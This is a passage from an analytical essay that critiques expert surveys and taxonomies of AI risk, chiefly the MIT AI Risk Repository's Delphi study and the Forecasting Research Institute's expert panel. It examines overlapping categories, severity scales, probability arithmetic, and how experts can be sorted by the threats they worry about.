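| Loss of control | AI misalignment; partly dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency and multi-agent risks |
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams; disinformation, surveillance and influence |
| Power concentration | Power centralization, which also covers the unfair distribution of benefits |
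| Democratic erosion | None of its own; partly disinformation, surveillance and influence, and loss of consensus reality |
| Existential risk | None: it appears only as a level of severity |

Slattery and colleagues say the domains are not mutually exclusive, and give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which fits both misinformation and malicious use. But they coded each of the 1,725 risks under the "single most relevant category", so the counts don't show the overlap.

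Slattery and colleagues used a different rule for the causal taxonomy, putting any risk that fitted several options into "Other". About 21% of the coded risks went there on the question of who or what causes the harm, which gives some idea of how often the choice between humans and AI systems didn't work. The domain taxonomy has no equivalent, so nobody can tell whether 5% or 50% of its entries could plausibly have gone into another category. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

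Overlap between categories does little harm in a database, because a user who can't find disinformation under one heading can look under another. It causes more trouble when the 24 categories become survey questions.

### How the experts answered

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts included risk managers at banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and national policymakers, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's web page about the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

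The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others said and why, and may then change their answers. It ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the categories in which they claimed relevant knowledge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

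For each category, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, experts divided one total among all the scenarios. Here they divide points only within each category, so an expert who thinks an AI-designed plague belongs under two categories can count it in full under both. This better shows how seriously experts take any one category, but the categories' figures can't be added together.

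The table shows the five categories with the highest average severity.

| Category | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
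| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Eighteen of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level and warn that small changes to their definitions could move some categories across it.

The intervals show roughly how much each average might have changed if a different sample of similar experts had responded. They overlap so much that the order of the leading categories is uncertain. They also don't measure accuracy, since the experts could agree closely and still be wrong.

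A reader who looks only at the top five will miss AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control. Its chance of catastrophe was about 17%, well above false information, yet it isn't in the table because Saeri and colleagues ranked the categories by mean severity. Two invented risks show how this can happen:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean |
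|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 3.35 |
| Risk B | 0% | 15% | 35% | 40% | 10% | 3.45 |

Risk A is twice as likely as risk B to be catastrophic, but B has the higher mean. In the mean, the step from severe to catastrophic counts for no more than the step from negligible to minor, although the scale runs from minor injuries to more than a million deaths. The percentages are a better guide for anyone mainly interested in catastrophes.

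The MIT AI Risk Repository's interactive ranking, *AI Priority Risk View*, somewhat confusingly describes its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose" catastrophic. Experts assigned points to the levels instead of choosing one. The 21.5% is the average of the points they gave to catastrophic, and it could arise if nearly all of them gave it around 20% or if a fifth of them were almost certain of catastrophe.

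### What changed under pragmatic mitigations

Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but even then they gave each risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10%. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment.

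Some of the biggest percentage-point falls were in categories that started high, partly because a risk at 20% has more room to fall than one at 10%. Proportional changes are a fairer comparison. Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, dangerous capabilities by a little over 40%, weapons and cyberattacks by about the same, and power centralization by just under 40%. This fits the view of one expert, who called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are also well placed to collect its benefits. But the differences are small, and the published figures are rounded.

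The steep fall for competitive dynamics may be partly due to the scenario's wording. That category covers developers and states that race each other and cut corners on safety. Under the scenario, experts assume that the same developers and states make a sensible effort to reduce risks, which rules out part of the danger before anyone rates it.

Saeri and colleagues described the scenario in only one sentence because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer people's answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies. One participant wondered how much of the change came from people subtracting a round number such as 5 or 10.

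### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

"Catastrophic" covered very different events: more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably large harm to things like rights and privacy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after trying the survey out on six people and finding that AI-related damage might already exceed that amount.

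Even the higher threshold, $100 billion, seemed low to some participants. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more than $20 billion of damage a year (apparently $100 billion divided by five years), and that AI-assisted attacks alone exceeded that amount. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's pay, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The same expert asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, since "severe" stopped at the lower figure and "catastrophic" began at the higher one.

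In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, says that people would treat a 10% risk of this kind as intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. That is probably true of a 10% chance of a million deaths, but less obviously true of a 10% chance that online crime costs another $20 billion a year. Readers can't tell from the published averages which of the two an expert had in mind.

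The severity scale also puts existential threats on the same level as a million deaths, so the study gives no estimate of existential risk. Its 21.5% is therefore not comparable with the AI Impacts figures on extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced much lower probabilities.

### Democratic collapse as a level of harm

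None of the 24 categories is called democratic erosion. Democracy appears instead on the severity scale, where "democratic norms" is one of ten areas of harm:

| Level | What it means for democracy | What it means for lives |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No impact, or slight irregularities | No injuries, or minor ones |
| Minor | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths |
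| Substantial | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of institutions | 1 to 99 casualties |
| Severe | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Up to one million deaths |
| Catastrophic | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | More than one million deaths, or an existential threat |

A good argument for this arrangement is that the collapse of a democracy is an outcome several of the 24 risks could cause, so a separate category for it would have created another overlap. An expert who fears it can give points to the catastrophic level under disinformation, power centralization or any other risk that might cause it. One participant did this explicitly, explaining that democratic norms seemed the most relevant area for judging disinformation.

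Experts gave each category one set of points covering all ten areas of harm, so the 18.0% for power centralization might mostly reflect fears of permanent dictatorship or mostly fears of economic loss. The written comments include both sorts of concern. One expert justified points for severe harm by describing how big companies could drive new AI laboratories out of the market and wipe out their investors. Another imagined a few companies selling personal data to a government for surveillance. A campaigner who cites the 18.0% as support for work on AI-enabled coups would therefore be overstating the result.

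To separate these concerns, experts would have had to rate each of the ten areas under each of the 24 risks. That is 240 sets of points for a single scenario, too many to expect anyone to finish. Experts could instead have marked the area of harm they mainly had in mind, which would have added only one tick per category.

The levels also don't match across areas. Election interference counts as minor, the same level as a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. An authoritarian takeover of a country is severe, but a "total surveillance state" is catastrophic, so experts could place the same regime at either level depending on whether they considered its elections or its surveillance. The scale leaves unclear whether "authoritarian lock-in" has to be global, so permanent authoritarian rule over one country is hard to place. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent and suggest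 that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

### Where the 24 categories overlap

The two categories with the highest chances of catastrophe in the table, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", are also the hardest to tell apart. Saeri and colleagues place a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if misuse, misalignment or accident could each cause it. They concede that an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

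The rule is difficult to apply because the two categories are defined on different bases. Weapons and cyberattacks is defined by who acts and by what means, while dangerous capabilities is defined by what an AI system can do, whoever directs it. The experts didn't always keep to this distinction. One cited drone warfare in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, although it fits the definition of weapons at least as well. Misalignment also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, because its definition includes AI systems that use such capabilities to seek power.

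Three of the categories deal with false content. *False information* covers AI systems' inadvertent errors, and *Disinformation, surveillance and influence* covers deliberate campaigns. *Loss of consensus reality* covers a possible result, that people no longer share an understanding of what is real. A faked video of a candidate could belong to the second category and contribute to the third. Saeri and colleagues give a similar example among their limitations, saying that disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions are linked but "our taxonomy forced distinct labels".

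Other categories cause one another, and the experts handled this in incompatible ways. One counted the harm under the cause, giving governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to reckless racing and unsafe systems. Another rated lack of transparency low because its consequences were already counted under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but if the whole panel had adopted the first, the scores for governance, competition and transparency would have risen, and readers would have mistaken this for greater concern.

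The Delphi rounds may have reduced some of these differences, since participants could read how others understood a definition and revise their answers, but the rounds couldn't remove an overlap in the definitions themselves.

### Why the probabilities don't add up

MIT Sloan warns readers not to combine the figures for different risks, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The figures for the 18 risks at 10% or more therefore don't show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen.

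The chance of at least one of two events is the sum of their probabilities minus the chance that both happen. For dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), the missing number is the chance of both:

| How the two relate | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| The two are independent | 4.5% | 38.0% |
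| They never happen together | 0% | 42.5% |

The answer lies between 21.5% and 42.5%, and the study's data can't narrow that range because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about joint probabilities. The range is also approximate, since it treats two averages as one person's beliefs, although they came from somewhat different groups of experts.

If there is a large chance of catastrophe in both categories, they may describe the same event, such as an engineered plague that counts under each. Or they may describe separate events with a common cause, such as a race between states that leads to both a cyberwar and an escaped AI system. The arithmetic is the same either way, but in the second case there are two catastrophes to prevent instead of one.

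With more categories, the range becomes too wide to be useful. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all described the same underlying danger, it would be 10%. Quoting the 85% means assuming the risks are independent, which the researchers think is wrong.

### Merging and splitting the top concerns

The experts also answered a simpler question. Each of them saw all 24 categories and picked up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. If everyone had used all three picks and spread them evenly, each category would have received 12.5%. The leading five did a good deal better:

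| Category | Share of experts who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Overlap affects the result in this format because each expert had a limited number of picks, which were split among similar categories. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are an obvious pair to merge. If everyone who picked loss of consensus reality also picked disinformation, 22.1% of experts would have picked the merged category. If no one picked both, the share would be 43.7%.

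The merged category would overtake weapons and cyberattacks unless about 17% of all experts picked both of the categories being merged, which means nearly four in five of those who picked loss of consensus reality. That much overlap is unlikely. If people made the two choices independently, about 5% would have picked both, and the merged category would have roughly 39%. So the finding that weapons and cyberattacks worried the most experts probably depends on listing damage to public information under more than one heading.

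But it would be unfair to merge only one pair. By the same reasoning, weapons and cyberattacks could be merged with dangerous capabilities, and together they would have between 26.8% and 48.4%. Either merged category might then come first. These figures are also only estimates of what experts would have chosen from a shorter list, because an expert who picked two similar categories would have had a pick left over.

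Splitting a category has the opposite effect. Saeri and colleagues admit that the weapons and cyberattacks category covers everything from national programmes for autonomous weapons to a lone person with ordinary AI tools. If the two had been listed separately, and those who picked the combined category had divided evenly between them, each would have received 13.4%. That is barely more than an even spread of choices across the list would give, and neither would have come near the top five.

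The comments show that some experts used several picks on one worry. Saeri and colleagues print the same remark, about criminals who use AI tools to automate attacks and scams, under security vulnerabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. If the expert who wrote it picked all three categories, as seems likely, that expert used every pick on a single trend. The expert who worried about companies selling data to governments said the three chosen risks were most concerning in combination. This is the kind of combined threat model Bales describes, but the survey recorded it as three separate concerns.

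None of this much changes the standing of power centralization, which came second without any merging of categories and was also among the five most severe risks. Its share was far above the 3.9% in the UCL survey, though respondents to that survey could name only one worry and had no list to choose from.

### The panel and the defence of the design

Saeri and colleagues invited experts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let people volunteer, so the sample was not random. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. Four in five participants were in Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

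A less familiar problem is that experts rated only their own fields. People often work on a danger because they think it is serious, so each category may have been rated by the people most inclined to rate it highly. That would raise all the ratings, but not necessarily by the same amount. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stay above 10% under pragmatic mitigations, and at most 34 people rated it. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because every expert chose from the full list, but it meant people were judging risks they knew less about. Overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns but only twentieth by severity, and Saeri and colleagues can't say whether the severity scale leaves something out or the non-specialists were reacting to the news.

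The researchers give good reasons, mostly practical, for accepting a coarse list of 24 categories and an imperfect severity scale. They wanted the broadest classification available, and judged alternatives such as the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act too narrow or too tied to one set of rules. Finer categories would have asked too much of participants, who already had to rate two scenarios and then judge how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and who should deal with it. They argue that any comparison between deaths and damaged democracies involves awkward judgements, and that it was better to make those judgements openly than to leave democracy out of the severity scale.

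The paper doesn't justify the overlaps, which a longer list could easily have made worse. It also contradicts itself about whether the categories overlap. Its supplementary material says that Slattery and colleagues designed the taxonomy to be mutually exclusive, and that this was important because experts needed to rate risks "that were clearly distinct from one another". But a footnote in the main text says the categories are not mutually exclusive, as do Slattery and colleagues themselves. The footnote is right, so this reason for choosing the taxonomy fails for some of its most prominent categories.

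Saeri and colleagues suggest further studies to agree on a better severity scale and to study the highest-priority categories in more detail. Measuring the overlaps between categories would take less work. The researchers have put the study's data online, and anyone with the individual answers could count how many experts picked both disinformation and loss of consensus reality. For the severity ratings, a future round could ask experts who rate dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks how likely a single event is to be a catastrophe in both categories.

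## The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about countable events

The experts in the MIT study rated risks such as "power centralization" without knowing which events would prove them right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, prefers questions about events that people can check, such as how many of the largest economies have authoritarian governments. Nobody has to sort these events into categories, but each one captures only part of the threat it represents.

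The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the answers.

### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Unlike the MIT participants, most of them don't specialise in AI risk. The institute also surveys about 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Most of them earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. A third group of about 1,400 people represents the American public.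 These are the group sizes in 2025, and some members may not have answered every wave.

For many questions, respondents had to assume that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues give the definitions that the panel used in 2025:

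| | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Homes | In some homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help | In any home, robots do such chores faster than most people and fix the plumbing too |

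These describe what AI can do, regardless of how many people use it. A skill counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence. That seems overstated, since AI makes hardly any scientific breakthroughs in this scenario. But the slow scenario assumes progress beyond 2025, so comparing it with the rapid one shows the effect of faster progress rather than of AI as such.

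The survey is also a poor guide to how likely each scenario is. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave rapid progress 23% and slow progress 28%, but the question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid should have answered 20% for rapid. The forum writer titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question. The institute corrected the report's wording and said the problem didn't affect the main findings. Forecasts that assume a particular scenario don't depend on these percentages, but averaging across the scenarios does.

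### Four events that stand in for threats

| Threat | Event | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and misuse | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Catastrophe by any mechanism | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Democratic erosion | At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040 | About 25% if progress is rapid |
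| Cybercrime | Losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion if progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid |

Experts put the chance of the harm event at 62%, superforecasters at 70%, and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters said that, if the event happens at all, it has a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives very roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

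An AI-assisted cyberattack that gets out of its operators' control would count once here, whereas under the five labels people could argue over whether it was misuse or loss of control. However, the 62% figure doesn't show which kind of event to prevent. The institute partly addresses this by asking separately what forecasters expect.

The catastrophe question has a far higher threshold, roughly 800 million deaths at today's population. If progress is slow, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly could happen.

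A precise definition doesn't supply evidence for the forecast, however. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI don't come from any validated method, so policymakers shouldn't treat them like other forecasts. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable. His positions are consistent, because the essay doesn't reject forecasting in general. Its criticism also applies to the 10% figure, since AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale. It applies much less to the cybercrime forecast, because forecasters have past figures to start from and the first results will soon be in.

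The democracy question uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming any scenario, the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 25% chance that two of the other eight will join them and a 5% chance that the total will reach five or more. This is a demanding test of democratic erosion because the index has two classes between full democracy and authoritarian state, so a country could lose fair elections and still count as a "hybrid regime".

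Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 is 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Many forecasters expected deception through deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. The measure therefore reflects fraud more than attacks on hospitals or power grids, although a survey might put both under "cyber". It also counts only losses that victims report.

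### When a catastrophe counts as AI's

For the cybercrime and democracy questions, the institute compares the totals forecast under each scenario. The difference shows how much forecasters think faster AI progress would add, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused a particular fraud or the fall of a particular democracy. The harm event and the catastrophe do require deciding what caused them, because they count only if AI was responsible.

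Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting over a border. One side's AI warning system falsely reports incoming missiles and recommends an immediate launch. Officers once had time to check such reports, but the army has cut decision time to four minutes to keep up with its rival. The president approves the launch, and within three years the war and the famine that follows kill a billion people.

More than 10% of people have died, so this is a global catastrophe. Whether it is an AI catastrophe depends on the wording. It is "AI-related" because AI clearly contributed, but it is harder to call it "directly caused by AI" when a human gave the order and the weapons had existed for decades. The institute's summary uses both phrases for its question. A later post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), uses "proximate cause", which could arguably mean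 either the warning system or the president.

A question's wording can change the answer a great deal. A forecaster might see a 15% chance of a global catastrophe this century, with five percentage points for AI systems that turn on people, five for wars that AI escalates, and five for wars and pandemics in which AI plays no part. She might also think that half of the escalated wars would have become catastrophes without AI.

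| What counts as an AI catastrophe | Chance | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI directly caused it | 5% | 33% |
| It would not have happened without AI | 7.5% | 50% |
| AI played a part in it | 10% | 67% |

The forecaster believes the same things about the world in every row. Her figures are invented, but the totals in the last row match the survey's medians for rapid progress, which were 10% for an AI-related catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause. The institute also calculated AI's share for each respondent, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

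Respondents' written reasons show that they disagreed about this. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share rejected this argument and treated the main non-AI dangers, which might include a pandemic or a war between great powers, as substantial in their own right.

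The entanglement argument may well hold in a world of rapid progress, but it makes AI's share less informative. If every army and laboratory uses AI, every catastrophe will involve it, just as every factory fire now happens in a building with electricity. AI's share would then be 100% even if AI had halved the total risk by helping people detect outbreaks and avoid wars.

If progress is slow, the AI risk is 2% and AI accounts for about 30% of the total risk, which implies a total of roughly 7%, compared with 15% if progress is rapid. The risk that forecasters don't attribute to AI is about 5% in both cases. If they had just relabelled ordinary wars and pandemics as AI catastrophes, that risk should have been smaller with rapid progress, so most of them seem to expect rapid progress to add new danger. This check is rough, because dividing and subtracting medians mixes the answers of different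 people.

A catastrophe that followed Bales's polycrisis model would be even harder to attribute, because many separate harms would contribute to it. It might not meet the definition at all if the deaths came slowly. For example, a collapse that killed 3% of people in each of four successive five-year periods would not reach 10% in any of them.

### Beside the MIT study's 21.5%

The MIT experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and the institute's experts gave an AI-driven harm event 62%. These figures measure different things in nearly every respect:

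| | Harm event | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like rights |
| Period | To the end of 2050 | 2025 to 2030 |
| Scope | Any AI-driven event | One of 24 risk categories |
| Assumption about policy | None stated | No additional measures against AI risks |
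| Who answered | Experts on AI, economics and policy | Experts who claimed knowledge of that category |
| Figure reported | Median | Mean |

The comparison is stranger when the periods are about the same length. The institute's forecasts imply roughly a 16% chance of a harm event from any kind of AI risk by 2031. Any single event that met the MIT study's threshold for deaths or money would also meet the institute's, so the 16% ought to be the larger number.

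Several of the differences could explain why it isn't. The MIT figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, and it comes from specialists rating their own subject. The MIT threshold also covers harms to rights and democracy that need not involve deaths or financial losses. And MIT FutureTech asked about levels of harm "over the next 5 years", which respondents could read as a running total. Five years of cybercrime at the 2025 level would cost about $105 billion, enough to pass the MIT threshold if AI caused nearly all of it, but any single fraud would fall far short of the institute's threshold.

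The two thresholds also differ in how many deaths they treat as equivalent to $100 billion. The MIT scale equates that sum with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while the harm event equates it with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. An MIT expert could therefore reach "catastrophic" most easily through financial losses, while a panellist could reach the harm event most easily by imagining one bad train crash.

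News reports tend to omit such details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the 21.5% as a roughly 20% chance that AI will acquire the abilities of a dangerous weapon or do harm on a scale that might kill millions. That description leaves out that meeting the financial threshold could be enough, even without any deaths.

### Threats that the events leave out

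Strict criteria can exclude an event very close to the one people had in mind. The panel also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

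Leaving out loss of control is a more serious omission, because people can lose control without anyone dying. Under gradual disempowerment, for instance, people could live comfortably without any say, and this would not count under the catastrophe question. An accident along the way might count as the harm event, but so would the same accident in a world where people stayed in charge.

The institute has tried to write a broader question before. Josh Rosenberg, who works there, explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team had wanted to stay close to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. After interviewing experts, they still had no satisfying way to determine whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. They settled on extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, which could mean a population below one million for at least a million years. That is countable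 in principle, but no forecaster would live to see whether a collapse lasted that long.

Some concentrations of power would also go uncounted. A ruler of a country that is already authoritarian could use AI to make his power permanent, and the number of authoritarian states would stay the same. A coup in a country outside the ten largest economies would not be counted either. Power can also move to companies while elections continue as before, and a country's democracy rating might not reflect that shift for years, if ever. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that almost all the experts consulted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed that AI laboratories are already gaining power relative to the public sector.

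In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models make similar forecasts, including one about "AI-enabled human disempowerment". The four models' median forecast is a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from the human experts. Asking about disempowerment separately produces a probability estimate for that danger, but someone will still have to decide what would show that it had happened.

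## Sorting people and organisations by the threats they worry about

Expert surveys show how seriously a group takes each threat, but not which members worry about which threats. Anyone drawing a stakeholder map has to label people and organisations, most of which worry about more than one threat.

### Two outlooks among 111 AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sorted experts by their general outlook on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of them were academic researchers and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.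 Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the main questions.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine. The answers to several statements tended to go together, and Field describes two outlooks on that basis:

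| | AI as a controllable tool | AI as an uncontrollable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical beliefs | Future AI systems will have no goals of their own; people can always turn them off; talk of catastrophe is overstated | Advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control; technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Pace of development | Build artificial general intelligence soon, or as fast as possible | Take precautions and put safety research first |
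| Knowledge of safety research | Lower | Higher |

These are groups of beliefs, and Field doesn't count how many experts belong to each. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so knowing one of a person's beliefs does little to predict their others.

Many respondents must have held beliefs from both columns. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone can find the public debate exaggerated and still want researchers to take the danger seriously. But a map that assigns each person a single outlook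 can't classify these respondents well.

Field also asked how well people knew some concepts from safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) The survey also covered *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI system, compared with 41% of the rest.

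Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The numbers are also small. About 23% of respondents, roughly 25 people, knew scalable oversight, so the 15% represents about four of them. The short readings hardly changed anyone's answers, which counts slightly against ignorance as the main cause, though reading an extract for a few minutes teaches people little about a field.

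The bigger problem for anyone mapping threats is that "controllable tool" covers both people who expect AI to obey and therefore aren't worried, and people who expect it to obey but worry about who will give the orders. In the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, the plotters rely on AI systems that do what they want. Asked about misconceptions, one of Field's respondents said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. The two outlooks concern whether AI will stay under control, so they can help place people on loss of control, but they are of little help with power concentration, misuse or democratic erosion.

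### Forty people working on AI and democracy

Interviews give people more room to express several worries at once. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) reports on interviews with 40 funders, researchers, advocates, technologists and policy experts, mostly American, from the summer and autumn of 2025. The Packard Foundation, an American charity that two of the three authors work for, commissioned the interviews. The interviewees came from organisations such as the Ford Foundation, the Brennan Center for Justice and Google's Jigsaw unit. None represented venture capital or the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

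Shevin and colleagues grouped what people said under seven themes:

- democracy in the age of AI
- the economy, labour and material conditions
- civic life and information
- the use of AI in government
- the governance of AI
- national security and systemic risk
- what philanthropy should do.

The seven themes group remarks instead of people, so one interviewee could contribute to all of them. This avoids assigning each person to a single category, but the themes are subjects of conversation more than threats. For example, market concentration is listed as a topic under the economy, but worries about concentrated corporate power came up in nearly every theme. A reader who saw only the headings would therefore mistake power concentration for a purely economic concern.

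One interviewee said in a single answer that AI might take over the world, and that if people solved that, it might enable authoritarians, and after that terrorists. Even if people solved all of those problems, the interviewee said, unemployment might still exceed 85%, which would raise the question of what supports democratic participation. The answer covers loss of control, power concentration, misuse and democratic erosion, and the interviewee evidently took all of them seriously.

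The same person said the field has a "missing middle", because people who expect AI to be a huge deal mostly work on existential risk, while people who work on ethics and fairness mostly think AI isn't very good. If that's right, the two camps disagree partly about how capable AI will become, which none of the five labels covers. Two organisations might both score highly on democratic erosion and still find it hard to work together, because one is preparing for superhuman AI and the other for faulty benefits software.

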